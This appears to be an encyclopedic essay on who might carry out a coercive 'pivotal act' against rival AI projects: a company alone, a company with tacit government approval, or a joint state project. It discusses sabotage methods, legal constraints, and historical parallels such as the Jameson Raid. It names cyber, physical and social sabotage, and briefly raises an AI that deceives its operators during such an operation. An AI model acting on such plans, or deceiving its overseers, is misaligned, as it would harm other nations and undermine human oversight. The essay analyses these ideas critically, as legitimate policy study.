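# Private AI lab versus state execution of drastic safety interventions

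## What is a drastic safety intervention, and who might carry one out?

A drastic safety intervention is a forcible or coercive act meant to stop other people from building dangerous artificial intelligence. Examples include wrecking a competitor's computers or making a credible threat to do so. The idea comes from the AI safety field, a loose community of researchers who study how advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and how to prevent one. By the early 2020s, some of these researchers had concluded that the first developer to build a very powerful AI it could trust would have to use it against every other project still running.

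That conclusion leaves open who "whoever" is. A frontier company, meaning one of the few firms that train the most capable AI models, might act alone or with the quiet approval of its home government, that of the country where it has its headquarters. The government might also take over the project, or run it together with companies, and give the order itself. State involvement may resolve the domestic objections to a private firm carrying out such an intervention, but abroad it could turn a corporate seizure of power into an attack by one nation on others.

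### Why some researchers thought it necessary

The field calls a drastic safety intervention a *pivotal act*, meaning a single large act that changes humanity's course enough to remove the danger. The original definition is grander, covering "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, a forum post that quotes this definition, complains that most people never read it. They picked the term up from context around 2021, when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, released a series of conversations. The complaint is fair, because the definition is deliberately narrow. It excludes useful research papers and sensible regulations that lower the risk a little.

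A drastic safety intervention is a pivotal act that uses coercion. The definition of a pivotal act doesn't itself require force. In one stock example, an AI copies fifty researchers into software and runs them ten thousand times faster than real time, so that they can solve the safety problem before anyone builds something lethal, and no rival loses any property.

The best-known argument that a pivotal act is necessary comes from *AGI Ruin* (2022) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking, and an AGI is "aligned" if it reliably does what its builders want. Yudkowsky argues that the technology will spread because graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used to train AI, are everywhere and algorithms keep improving. He estimates that two years after the leading developer becomes able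 to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. If all the major actors hold back, they only delay the danger, unless hardware and software progress stops worldwide. It also wouldn't help if the leader built a weak, harmless system, because that would do nothing to stop a competitor that catches up six months later. He concludes that while only one or a few actors have AGI, the leader must do something that prevents everyone else from building an unaligned one.

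His usual example was "burn all GPUs". He said he did not advocate this and meant it as a mild overestimate of how much power the real act would need. He also said that no gentle version exists, because an AI strong enough to stop every other project in the world cannot be safe merely because it is weak.

MIRI had earlier recommended that developers aim for AI just capable enough to end the "acute risk period", the time during which anyone who works out how to build AGI might promptly destroy the world with it. Some readers thought this was MIRI's own plan. *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"* explained that MIRI was describing what a good outcome would probably involve and was not trying to build AGI. In 2023, MIRI shifted to seeking an international agreement to halt AGI development.

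How widely did people hold the coercive view? The researcher Andrew Critch (2022), in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, reported hearing it from dozens of people, at least a dozen of whom were not joking. He set their reasoning out in three steps:

1. AGI could cause human extinction unless its builders align it with great care.
2. If the first group builds a safe AGI but lets other projects continue, one of those projects will probably build an unsafe one in the end.
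3. Therefore the first group should use its AGI to build the means of destroying the other groups' hardware.

Critch accepts the first two steps, though he would change "the group allows" to "the world allows". He rejects the third because a company with startling capabilities can show them to influential outsiders and help those outsiders regulate, instead of doing everything itself by force.

The second step is less certain than either man acknowledges. One reader of Critch's post asked why a safe AGI in the lead could not protect people while the other projects carried on. It could supply vaccines against engineered viruses, deter attackers by threatening to respond, and help rivals strike bargains. The same reader then noted that caution takes time and money, so the careful project may lose its lead and, with it, much of its ability to protect anyone. Nobody has settled the empirical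 questions of how long a careful leader would stay ahead and whether attack is easier than defence at that level of technology. Anyone who proposes a drastic safety intervention is assuming that the lead would be too short and that attack is easier.

### What "forcibly" covers

Critch defines forcible methods as those that violate, or threaten to violate, private property or the norms of public communication, and he lists four. Cyber sabotage means breaking into competitors' computer systems and destroying their data. Physical sabotage means destroying the hardware that AI depends on, without directly harming people. Social sabotage means using AI-produced mass media campaigns to get competitors shut down by legal means. The fourth method is threats, in which the group displays its power to do any of these things and then bargains.

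None of the four requires anyone to die, which is part of their appeal to the people who propose them. Physical sabotage is easy to recognise as force because it leaves broken machines. Social sabotage is harder to recognise because it ends with a regulator or court closing a company under a valid law, and the wrong lies in how the public came to demand the closure.

Any of these is a pivotal *act* if one actor does the whole thing. Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) contrasts this with a "pivotal process", in which several states and companies each bring about part of the change. His example is an "immune system" for the internet, with much stronger security everywhere and a network of devices that can disable equipment on which a rogue AI appears to be running. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a process if many countries each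 designed, built and installed their own part. Critch thinks the process is the safer aim. Yudkowsky replied in the comments by asking who would run the devices, and what would happen to a country that refused to let anyone monitor its computers. Even if many actors share the work, the process is still coercive towards those who refuse.

### Three executors

The *executor* is the actor that decides on the intervention and carries it out. Another reader of Critch's first post suggested that any such plan needs some mix of technical and political ability, and that a group with less of one will need more of the other. The extreme cases are a person who could build an all-powerful aligned AI without allies and a ruler who already controlled the world without AI. Real candidates fall somewhere between, and the three below differ mostly in how much the company relies on a state for political ability.

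| | Company alone | Company with tacit approval | Joint or nationalized project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The company's leaders | The company's leaders, knowing that the government could stop them | The government, or the government and the company's leaders together |
| Who knows beforehand | A few employees | Those employees and at least one official | The head of government and the staff who prepare the operation |
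| Whose resources | The company's | The company's, perhaps with some quiet help | The state's and the company's |
| Who answers afterwards | The company | The company in the first place; the government can deny that it knew | The government, and the company for its own part |

*Tacit approval* means that a government knows of the plan and lets it proceed, or signals support, without a formal order or legal authorization. Cases in the middle column therefore range from a minister nodding in support to an official reading a memo about the plan and filing it without objecting. A *joint project* is run by a government and one or more companies, which share control over how they use the AI. Merely owning shares in an AI company doesn't count, because the government may have no say in what the company does with its models.

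In 2022 all of this was remote. Critch took comfort then in the fact that the leading AI developers, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, did not seem to hold the pivotal-act philosophy, and nothing suggests that any of them has since adopted it. But on 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's own rules on dangerous capabilities. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that a model at this level can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. This is a company's assessment of its own product, and the ability it describes falls far short of being able to shut down another country's AI industry. But a private firm now has the kind of ability that cyber sabotage would need.

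The companies and the state have also grown closer. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that researchers at both firms, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that American security agencies, in a first announcement three days earlier, judged that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". So for a time a few people in two companies and some officials knew something about everybody's security that the public did not. They appear to have used the knowledge for defence, and consulting a government about disclosure is very different from asking its permission to attack someone. Still, a company that wanted to sound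 out an official about something more drastic would already have contacts in government.

Even the joint project now seems somewhat less strange. In June 2026, President Trump spoke favourably of partial government ownership of AI companies, calling it "a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Such ownership would be a step towards shared control, though it would not amount to it.

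### A test case

A hypothetical case helps compare those who might carry out an intervention. A company in country A has an AI that it trusts. The AI could disable, without casualties, the large AI training clusters in country B, A's rival, and country D, A's ally. These clusters are large groups of linked chips on which developers train their biggest models. The company's leaders sincerely believe that someone in B or D will otherwise build an AI that nobody can control. Neither B nor D has agreed to any such intervention.

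In version one, the company goes ahead without telling anyone. In version two, it first tells a senior official of A's government, who does not object. In version three, a joint project of the company and the government carries out the same operation on a formal order from A's head of government.

In all three versions, the same machines stop working and the same owners lose them. So if we should judge the versions differently, it must be because of differences in who made the decision, who knew about it and who is accountable for it.

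The case favors the executor by assuming that the AI does exactly what the company wants and that nobody gets hurt. No real decision-maker could count on either. Critch points out that an AI carrying out such an operation might be deceiving its operators or might have goals they do not understand. Setting this worry aside isolates the question of who acts, but it does not make the operation wise.

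The scenario includes an ally, Country D, because it would be hard to tell a safety measure from an ordinary attack in a contest between two powers if the only target were a rival. On the company's theory, an ally's clusters are just as dangerous, so an executor acting for safety has to disable them too, and then explain why to the ally.

The order in version three may not be an *authorization* in the strict sense, which is a formal decision by a body with the legal power to make it. A head of government can sign an order without having that power. Whether this order authorizes anything depends on A's constitution and on whether any law of A's could permit damage in B and D.

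### Accountability, reception and authority

Version three may be better because a government is accountable, but it may not be accountable to the people it harms. Accountability means that somebody can demand reasons from the executor, judge them and impose consequences, before or after the act. In country A, that might be a court, a legislature or the voters, all of whom are in A. The people whose property the operation destroyed are in B and D, and they cannot vote A's leaders out.

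How B and D would react to the act is a separate question, and mostly one of prediction. B's leaders might see it as a crime by a firm or an attack by a state, and might respond with a lawsuit, sanctions or missiles. A flawless procedure in A might not calm them, and could even alarm them more, since a signed order from the head of government removes any doubt about who was behind the act.

A further question is whether anyone in A has the moral authority to make this decision for people in B and D at all. Good procedure in A doesn't settle this, and neither does a mild reaction in B, since a weak country may put up with an act because it can do nothing about it.

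The word "legitimate" tends to blur these matters. In the moral sense, an actor is legitimate if it has the right to decide for others. In the sociological sense, it is legitimate if people widely accept that it has that right. An actor can have either kind of legitimacy without the other. Country A's public might approve of an operation that A had no right to conduct, and an actor with a strong moral claim might find that nobody recognises it.

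Critch's first post originally referred to "legitimate global regulatory efforts", and a reader objected to the adjective. The reader pointed out that someone who says a medical test is not legitimate may mean that it does not work, has side effects, lacks the regulator's approval or is forbidden by the boss, and that the word makes each of these sound as if it implied the rest. Critch agreed and rewrote the sentence to refer to "a broader base of consensual actors". "The government approved it" is ambiguous in the same way. It may mean that competent officials checked the company's evidence, that A's law permits the operation, that A's voters would support it, or that other countries would tolerate it. In version two of the test case, it means only that one official did not object.

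## Would a company be justified in acting alone?

In version one of the test case, a company disables the clusters in B and D without telling anyone beforehand. Its leaders could argue that the company should do this because uncontrolled AI could soon kill everyone, governments will not prevent that in time, and the company can.

The "should" depends on a further, rarely stated assumption that anyone able to prevent a catastrophe ought to do so, by force if necessary, when nobody else will. Ordinary morality allows something similar when a passer-by breaks down a neighbour's door to put out a fire. But everyone on the street can see the smoke, and the neighbour will usually be grateful, whereas the owners of the clusters in B and D do not think there is any danger.

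Their disagreement matters because the test case assumes only that the company's leaders are sincere, and sincere leaders could still be wrong. Suppose five companies each have the means to act, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that disaster is close. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one attacks by mistake is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Philosophers call this problem the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act for everyone, the most alarmed member decides, even if all the others would hold back.

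The premise about governments has better support. In the comments under *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, the researcher John Wentworth pointed to gain-of-function research, in which biologists alter a pathogen in ways that can make it more infectious or more deadly. By 2022, governments had still not banned this research, despite frightening demonstrations and plenty of ideas for regulating it. Wentworth thought AI would be harder to regulate because the problems that worry him most are more difficult to notice than a plague, and because a giant industry depends on AI but not on gain-of-function research. In 2025, President Trump ordered a halt to US federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, but that came years after the demonstrations and fell far short of a worldwide ban.

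The idea that a company could carry out a drastic safety intervention looked like science fiction in 2022 and looks less so now. In his essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (April 2026), Yudkowsky compares Anthropic's model Claude Mythos to a state in the harm it could theoretically have done, because it can find critical security flaws in every operating system and browser. He thinks someone misusing it could have taken down the American power grid. But taking down a grid once would be much easier than preventing everyone from building dangerous AI for years. The company may not have much of a lead, either. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a work-in-progress note from the research organisation Forethought, lists "not much" among the things that might follow the first AGI. In that future, bottlenecks slow progress and competitors soon catch up.

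### Critch's Ideas A and B

Critch first separates two proposals. Idea A is that humanity should develop ways to destroy hardware in an emergency, such as non-nuclear devices that emit an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that ruins electronics. An emergency might be an AGI that has leaked onto the internet or an irresponsible nation that is developing AGI unsafely. Idea B is that AI developers should be the ones planning to build these devices. Critch accepts Idea A because ruining chips does less collateral harm than explosives or brainwashing campaigns, but he rejects Idea B.

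Most of his case against Idea B concerns what happens before the company acts. A company that plans to shut down all its rivals by force has to hire people who will at least tolerate a hostile stance towards the rest of the world. Those people will find it hard to collaborate in good faith with other institutions, which will then want less to do with the company. As the staff grows, "us against the world" becomes harder to sustain because fewer employees know each other. A new employee who voices an ordinary outside opinion starts to look like someone who might betray the plan. If the company does obtain a powerful technology, its staff will feel pressure to use it quickly, before competitors can shut the company down or defend themselves.

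The intention also changes how competitors behave. If they learn of it, perhaps from an employee who has changed jobs, they have reason to fear for their property and even their physical safety, since a raid on their hardware could hurt them if it went wrong. They also have reason to act first, so that they can impose their own theory of how to make AI safe. Critch expects this to produce more desperation and less care. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he adds that the company's own chief executive should be nervous, because developers who would violate other firms' boundaries for the greater good might one day leave with a thumb drive and use an AGI against their employer for the same reason.

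This is a good argument against founding a company to carry out a pivotal act, but it has less force against a company that finds itself able to carry one out. In 2022 Critch could reasonably assume that developing the means of attack would require a dedicated project, with years of recruitment and rumour. By 2026 general-purpose models that companies build to sell could break into well-protected systems. The leaders in version one might not have considered sabotage until the week they ordered it. But competitors would have reason to fear such a company even if nobody there intended sabotage, because they can see its capability but not what its leaders would do with it. The company would need to give outsiders some way to check on it, because a good reputation would not be enough.

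Idea A also has a problem, because "humanity" cannot carry it out. Some particular person or organisation has to store the devices and decide when to fire them. A commenter on the EA Forum copy of *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* wrote that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." The commenter argued that people who talk about pivotal acts picture a world in which they are worried and most organisations are not, so calling it the UN's job doesn't help if they can't persuade the UN to care. The commenter also agreed with Critch that advocating aggressive unilateral action does harm.

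Idea A is also less gentle than it appears, because Critch's example of an irresponsible nation means he accepts force across borders in some circumstances. In the comments on his second post, a reader with detailed knowledge of hardware security suspected that a non-nuclear pulse weapon would in practice be a missile with a conventional warhead. The reader asked what a system based in the United States would do on detecting a suspected rogue AI in China or Russia, and how often it would fire by mistake. Critch has given a strong reason to keep such a weapon away from AI companies, but he hasn't said who should have it.

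### Is it easier to act alone?

Wentworth objected that Critch had listed the difficulties of acting alone without comparing them with the difficulties of getting all the major governments to carry out an effective shutdown together. He did not deny that an intention to act alone would cause trouble. But he argued that anyone who prefers the joint strategy has to defend one of two claims: that a unilateral act would be so bad that people should accept a much higher chance of extinction to avoid it, or that aiming for a unilateral act would not reduce the chance of extinction by much more than aiming for a joint one. He guessed that most opponents of acting alone believed the second claim, but he could not find an argument for it in Critch's post.

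Critch replied that Wentworth was still judging the act in isolation from the intentions that would have to precede it. Wentworth said he had allowed for how others would react, but he thought that aiming to act alone raised the chance of carrying out the act "by multiple orders of magnitude", and that this outweighed everything else.

He gave no figures, but his claim rests mostly on pessimism about governments. If a company is two orders of magnitude, or 100 times, likelier to succeed than governments acting together, the governments' chance must be 1% or less, because a probability can't exceed 1.

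Such a large ratio also doesn't settle the matter. Suppose, for illustration, that governments acting together have a 0.1% chance of success, a company acting alone has a 10% chance, success guarantees survival, and humanity has a 50% chance of surviving if nobody succeeds. The joint strategy then gives an overall survival chance of 50.05%, and the solo strategy gives 55%. But the fear and racing that Critch describes could lower the chance of surviving a failed solo attempt. If that chance falls below about 44.5%, the solo strategy gives the lower overall chance of survival, even though it is still a hundred times more likely to succeed.

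Someone who thinks everybody dies unless a pivotal act succeeds would replace the 50% with zero, and on that assumption Wentworth is right that only the ratio matters. Critch had conceded only that another project would "likely" build an unsafe AGI eventually. They disagree about who should act largely because they disagree about how bad the world's prospects are if nobody does.

Another participant in the discussion assumed nothing about the odds and asked what the company would do after melting the GPUs. Every government would then consider it an enemy. Unless the company could defend itself militarily, governments would destroy it and rebuild the chip factories in a more hostile world with more reason to race. So the company would need an AI able to defeat every country's armed forces, and afterwards it would have to become the government or take over the existing ones. To the commenter,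 an AI that could safely do all that didn't seem much easier to build than a fully aligned one. Yet the appeal of a pivotal act, as the commenter understood it, was that a developer could carry it out without solving the whole alignment problem.

The person replying agreed that melting the GPUs would not count as a pivotal act unless something also prevented people from making new ones, but argued that the act need not anger governments. An AGI could use propaganda, or it could make tiny machines that destroy GPUs, are very hard to eradicate and do little else. The person replying offered these only to illustrate the range of possibilities, not as realistic proposals. The objector answered that propaganda on that scale would be another way of taking over the world's governments, and that people would find ways around whatever definition of "GPU" the machines used. The objector also argued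 that if a workable plan existed, somebody ought to be able to name one. Some people might be keeping a plan secret because it was dangerous to publish, the objector allowed, but outsiders had to give some weight to the possibility that these people were deluding themselves.

The objector has the stronger argument. Nobody in the thread remarked that both examples avoid retaliation by taking away other people's ability to judge what the company has done. Propaganda changes what people want so that they no longer object, and a machine that nobody can eradicate makes their objections useless. If the complaint against version one is that the company answers to nobody, a quieter act makes that problem worse.

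The EA Forum comment on the trade-off between technical and political ability suggests a more modest approach. It argues that a shock such as Covid-19 doesn't make political actors any smarter but can change their priorities. Somebody who had already met everyone at the FDA, the American drug regulator, and had vaccine factories and emergency trial designs ready would have had a much easier time getting rapid approval. An AI company could prepare for a scare in the same way. The company in version one has made no such preparations, so its leaders have little basis for saying that governments would not have acted.

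A reply that appears to be Critch's own described the trade-off as one between doing the most good alone and preserving other people's consent. That seems more accurate than the original version, which makes the two abilities sound interchangeable, as if a company with a good enough AI could do without politics. A better AI would make the operation in the test case more likely to work, but it would do nothing to secure B's and D's consent.

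### Yudkowsky's turn to law

In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote about what the leading developer would have to do, and Critch was not sure whether he meant to recommend that AI companies burn GPUs. In the comments on Critch's second post, Yudkowsky explained that he had written about burning GPUs "to be frank about these things being scary", and complained that Critch's alternative sounded milder only because it was vague.

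By 2023 he was proposing that states act. In an article for *TIME* magazine, he called for an international ban on further escalation of AI, and said countries enforcing it would have to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Some opponents took this as a call to bomb data centres, and he has since spent considerable effort explaining how a state enforcing a treaty differs from a private individual carrying out a bombing.

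*Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* is Yudkowsky's fullest account of that difference. He wrote it after somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. He grants the old libertarian point that all government rests on violence, since a person who refuses to pay taxes, then refuses the fine and then tries to escape from jail may end up shot. But people know they can avoid this by paying their taxes. In a well-run state, he argues, force is "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided", and it comes from a short list of sources whose rules an ordinary person can learn. Even when a law is unjust, the people living under it are better off if they can foresee the violence and avoid it.

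His preferred law would gather the specialised chips used for large AI systems into a limited number of data centres under international supervision. He wants the threat enforcing it to be explicit because he believes unclear warnings have started wars before. If North Korea stole chips and built an unmonitored data centre, he thinks the great powers should say plainly that they will destroy it with conventional weapons unless North Korea shuts it down, even though the country has around fifty nuclear bombs.

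The essay also argues that unlawful force would not work. A ban has to be effective everywhere, because an AI built in Iceland could kill people on the other side of the planet. If one researcher dies, someone else makes the next discovery a few months later. If one company fails, others buy the chips it would have bought. He writes that shutting down 5% of AI research doesn't save 5% of the people and only postpones everyone's death slightly. He compares violence against AI companies to killing puppies in the hope of curing a child's cancer, which wouldn't help no matter how desperate someone was.

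On predictability, the company in version one is much closer to the man with the truck bomb than to a tax collector. The owners in B and D had no rule to learn and received no warning, so they didn't know that anyone had forbidden what they were doing and could not have avoided the attack by behaving differently.

The company might try to fix this by publishing a rule, such as that it will disable any cluster above a certain size. Owners could then comply. But the announcement would also give B and D time to disconnect their machines, harden them or attack the company first, and it would be a threat, the last of Critch's four forcible methods. A state can publish its rules because it expects to win even when people know what is coming, but a private company that relies on surprise can't, unless it is already so strong that its own government couldn't stop it either. And if one company may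 issue such rules, others may too, and everyone would have to keep track of more people who might use violence.

The claim that unlawful force doesn't work transfers less well, because Yudkowsky's examples involve one researcher, one executive or one firm. His point about competitors stepping in doesn't obviously apply to an AI that could disable every large cluster in two countries at once. In 2022 he himself thought that destroying all the GPUs would work. He still thinks nobody is close to being able to control an AI that powerful, and on that view the company in version one is mistaken about its own system. The test case sets that worry aside. His remaining practical objections are that the operation covers only B and D, and that both can rebuild. The company would have to keep disabling clusters, in more and more places, for as long as the danger lasted. It would then be enforcing a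 worldwide ban by itself, without having asked anyone whether there should be one.

One commenter agreed that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism but denied that this is a reason to prefer states, since plenty of states use violence capriciously. When the English Parliament took up arms against Charles I in the 1640s, the commenter argued, its force was legitimate because it kept to norms that the Crown was violating, not because it was part of the state. The correction is fair, because Yudkowsky describes how a "high-functioning" state uses force and then asks for force by states, not all of which are high-functioning. His North Korean example has the same gap, since a country that never signed the treaty would get a clear warning but might well deny that any law bound it.

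The correction barely helps the company, though. Parliament could cite long-standing rights in English law that the king himself claimed to respect. No comparable norms permit a foreign firm to switch off someone else's cluster in D. The company could try to create such norms by arguing for them publicly and winning other countries' agreement, but then it would no longer be acting alone.

### What would stop it?

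Suppose that country A is the United States. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, makes it a crime to send a program or command that intentionally damages a "protected computer" without permission. This includes computers abroad if their use affects American commerce or communications, as the use of large clusters in B and D almost certainly would. A first offence on this scale carries up to ten years in prison, and conspiring to commit it is also a crime. The Act exempts lawfully authorized work by police and intelligence agencies, but it has no exception for a private company acting with good motives.

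The Neutrality Act, an older law, fits the case less neatly but bears more directly on who should make such decisions. Congress first passed it in 1794, and it survives as section 960 of title 18 of the US Code. It forbids anyone in the United States to launch or help prepare a "military or naval expedition or enterprise" against a country with which the nation is at peace, with a penalty of up to three years in prison. Congress wanted to prevent private citizens from drawing the country into foreign wars, and prosecutors later used the law against adventurers who raised armed bands to invade Latin American territory. A fleet of drones sent to destroy chips in B would be a fairly natural modern example. It is much less clear whether a purely digital operation is a "military enterprise". The company could not defend itself by arguing that B is a rival, because rivals are usually at peace with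 each other, and D is an ally.

The company's lawyers would presumably plead necessity, the defence that covers someone who breaks down a door to fight a fire, but it would be hard to establish. In 2001 the US Supreme Court described it as an open question whether federal courts can recognise this defence when Congress has not provided for it. Where courts do consider it, the defendant has to show that the harm was imminent and that there was no reasonable legal alternative. A company that told nobody what it knew would struggle to show that it had no such alternative.

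None of this would deter leaders who believe that the alternative to prison is extinction. Criminal law is more likely to matter before the plan is carried out. Because conspiracy is a crime, an employee who hears of the plan can report it, investigators can seek a search warrant, and a cautious engineer has a personal reason to refuse. These checks work only if enough people have to know about the plan. Sabotaging dozens of sites by conventional means would have needed hundreds of willing participants, but in version one the AI carries out most of the operation and a few employees are enough. As AI systems become more capable, their owners need less cooperation from people who might refuse.

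That leaves the board of directors. OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. The owners in B and D are certainly affected, but only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the balance. Delaware law also forbids directors from knowingly breaking the law, even for the company's benefit, so a board that took its duties seriously would have to vote against the operation whatever it thought of the danger.

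A board can also have less power in practice than its legal documents give it. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, as they were entitled to do. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The dispute was about who should run the company, and one can read it as a victory for the staff or as a failure of oversight. Either way, the board could not enforce its decision against people with a strong interest in the outcome.

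Lawyers and investors developed corporate boards to keep managers from wasting or stealing shareholders' money. The tools suit that purpose. Directors can replace the chief executive, auditors check the accounts, and an unhappy investor can sell. If a board approves a bad acquisition, the loss falls mainly on people who chose to own shares and could have sold them. The owners in B and D never invested in the company, so they have no shares to sell. The directors would also have to decide in secret, probably within days, on evidence about rival projects that came largely from the AI they were deciding whether to use.

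## What changes when the home government quietly approves?

In version two of the test case, the company's leaders tell a senior official in A's government their plan before they disable the clusters in B and D, and the official does not object. Someone outside the company has therefore had a chance to stop it. Whether the conversation makes the operation more acceptable depends on what the official's silence means.

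### Degrees of approval

In the weakest form of tacit approval, the government knows about the plan and doesn't object. It can also encourage the plan, as when a minister remarks over dinner that it would be good if B's clusters stopped working. It can help informally, perhaps by passing on the clusters' locations. Or it can wait to see whether the operation works before endorsing it.

Jason Healey's *Beyond Attribution* (2012), an issue brief for the American think tank the Atlantic Council, proposed a finer scale of government responsibility for cyber attacks. Healey thought analysts put too much effort into tracing the attacking machines, when policymakers mostly need to know which government to blame. His ten steps run from a government that fights the attack to one that takes part in it. The right-hand column applies them to the test case.

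| Healey's step | What the government does | Example in the test case |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State-prohibited | Helps to stop the attack | A's police raid the company in time |
| 2. State-prohibited-but-inadequate | Opposes the attack but can't stop it | A's police arrive too late |
| 3. State-ignored | Knows and takes no official action | An official hears the plan and says nothing |
| 4. State-encouraged | Encourages private attackers as a matter of policy | Ministers let the company know they would be pleased |
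| 5. State-shaped | Gives private attackers some support | An intelligence officer supplies a list of sites |
| 6. State-coordinated | Suggests operational details | An official asks the company to wait until after a summit |
| 7. State-ordered | Directs private attackers to act for it | An official tells the company to go ahead |
| 8. State-rogue-conducted | Loses control of some of its own cyber forces, which attack | A's military hackers borrow the AI without permission |
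| 9. State-executed | Attacks with its own cyber forces | A's military runs the operation alone |
| 10. State-integrated | Attacks with its own forces and private ones together | The joint project of version three |

Version one is roughly at step 2, since A's law forbids the operation but A's government fails to prevent it. Version two is at step 3, so the conversation has moved A one step. An official could move A to step 6 just by asking the company to hold off until after a summit, even if the official considers it ordinary prudence.

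The scale leaves out approval given after the act, though such approval can make the state responsible. In 1980 the International Court of Justice held that Iran's government had made the occupation of the American embassy in Tehran its own act by endorsing it.

The order of the steps is open to question. A government whose own officers defy it (step 8) ranks above one that deliberately hires outsiders to attack (step 7), so the scale seems to depend more on how close the attackers are to the state than on what its leaders chose. The scale also treats a government as a single actor. In version two, only one official knows of the plan. If that official is the head of government, A has ignored the plan, but if it is a deputy in the trade ministry, A's leaders might truthfully tell B that they never heard of it.

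In a later brief, *When 'Not My Problem' Isn't Enough*, Healey suggested that a country is more responsible for an attack passing through it if the attack is severe, obvious, long-lasting or easy for the country to stop. In version two, the attack's severity counts against A, and the ease of stopping it counts even more, because the official only had to say no.

### What each side gains

The government gains deniability. *Honing Cyber Attribution*, an article on state-sponsored hacking, describes how states hide their role in an attack by delegating it to people outside government. If version two goes wrong, A's leaders can tell B that a private firm broke A's law. If it goes well, they face fewer dangerous AI projects and never have to defend the decision.

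The company gains some protection from prosecution. In 1971 Howard Hunt, who worked for the White House, recruited several men to burgle the office of a psychiatrist whose patient had leaked the Pentagon Papers. A federal appeals court later overturned the convictions of two of the burglars, because they might reasonably have believed that Hunt had the authority to approve the break-in. The company in version two has a weaker claim, because the official in A only listened, whereas Hunt asked the burglars to act.

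But the company may never need to win that argument in court. Prosecutors would have to call a senior member of their own government to testify about what he knew, and their superiors might prefer not to bring the case. In version one, A's government has nothing to hide and can prosecute freely. In this respect, an official's quiet approval makes the company less accountable than it was when it acted alone.

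Quiet approval also leaves very little to examine. Nobody gave or signed an order, so a court has no order to review and a legislature has no signatory to question. The company might say that the government approved, while the official might say that he only listened politely to an alarming theory. Both could be describing the conversation as they remember it.

### The Jameson Raid

A dispute of this kind followed an invasion in southern Africa at the end of 1895. The British South Africa Company held a royal charter to govern a large territory and had its own armed police. Cecil Rhodes, who ran it, was also prime minister of Britain's Cape Colony. He wanted to bring the neighbouring Transvaal, a Boer republic with enormous gold mines, into a British federation. The Transvaal's president, Paul Kruger, taxed foreign mine owners and workers heavily and kept most of them from voting. Rhodes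 and his allies planned an uprising by these foreigners in Johannesburg while a company force under Leander Starr Jameson waited at the border to ride in and support it.

The rising failed, partly because the plotters couldn't agree which flag to fight under. On 28 December Jameson telegraphed that he would leave the next evening "unless I hear definitely to the contrary". The message arrived late, and his men cut the wires before anyone could call him back. He crossed the border with about 500 men and surrendered on 2 January, after a short campaign that killed people on both sides.

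Fitzpatrick recounts in *The Invasion* that when some of Jameson's men asked whether they were fighting under the Queen's orders, their officers answered that they would fight for the supremacy of the British flag. A considerable proportion then refused to go. Jameson also carried a letter from Johannesburg begging him to rescue women and children. He had obtained it about five weeks earlier with the date left blank, according to P. D. le Roux's University of Cape Town master's thesis, *The Jameson Raid*.

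Joseph Chamberlain, the British colonial secretary, had let the company have the strip of border land from which Jameson set out. When he heard of the raid, he said, "If this succeeds, it will ruin me", hurried to London and had his officials disown it. *Hurry up and prove it* (2023), a post on a South African military history blog, takes this reaction as a sign of innocence. It cites Edmund Garrett, a contemporary journalist, who concluded that Chamberlain may have known of "a raid" but did not know of "the raid".

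Le Roux uses the papers of Sir Graham Bower, sealed until 1946, to argue that Chamberlain was implicated. Bower was secretary to the British high commissioner at the Cape and had admitted knowing Rhodes's plans. The Colonial Office made him resign and later sent him to a lesser post in Mauritius, so he had good reason to resent it. Le Roux concedes this but considers him honest. The evidence also includes a letter from December 1895 in which Chamberlain, worried about a quarrel with the United States over Venezuela, told a senior official that the Johannesburg rising should come at once or wait a year or more.

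Garrett's distinction seems about right. Chamberlain probably knew of the planned rising and the force on the border, and had views on the timing, which would put him at about step 6 on Healey's scale. He does not seem to have known that Jameson would invade without a rising to support. An official in version two would be in much the same position. He would hear that the company could disable some clusters, but the company would later decide which ones, when, and whether to go ahead if part of the plan failed.

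Foreign governments reacted without waiting to establish what Chamberlain knew. On 3 January Kaiser Wilhelm II of Germany sent Kruger a telegram congratulating him on defeating the invaders without the help of friendly powers, which implied that such help might have come. The British press was furious with Germany, and London society made Jameson a hero. The raid became a quarrel between two great powers even though Chamberlain had already repudiated it.

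Kruger handed Jameson and his officers to Britain for trial, and a London court sentenced Jameson to fifteen months in prison. Transvaal judges sentenced the leaders in Johannesburg to death, but Kruger's government soon released them in return for heavy fines. Rhodes resigned as prime minister of the Cape, and nobody prosecuted him. Jameson took the same office in 1904.

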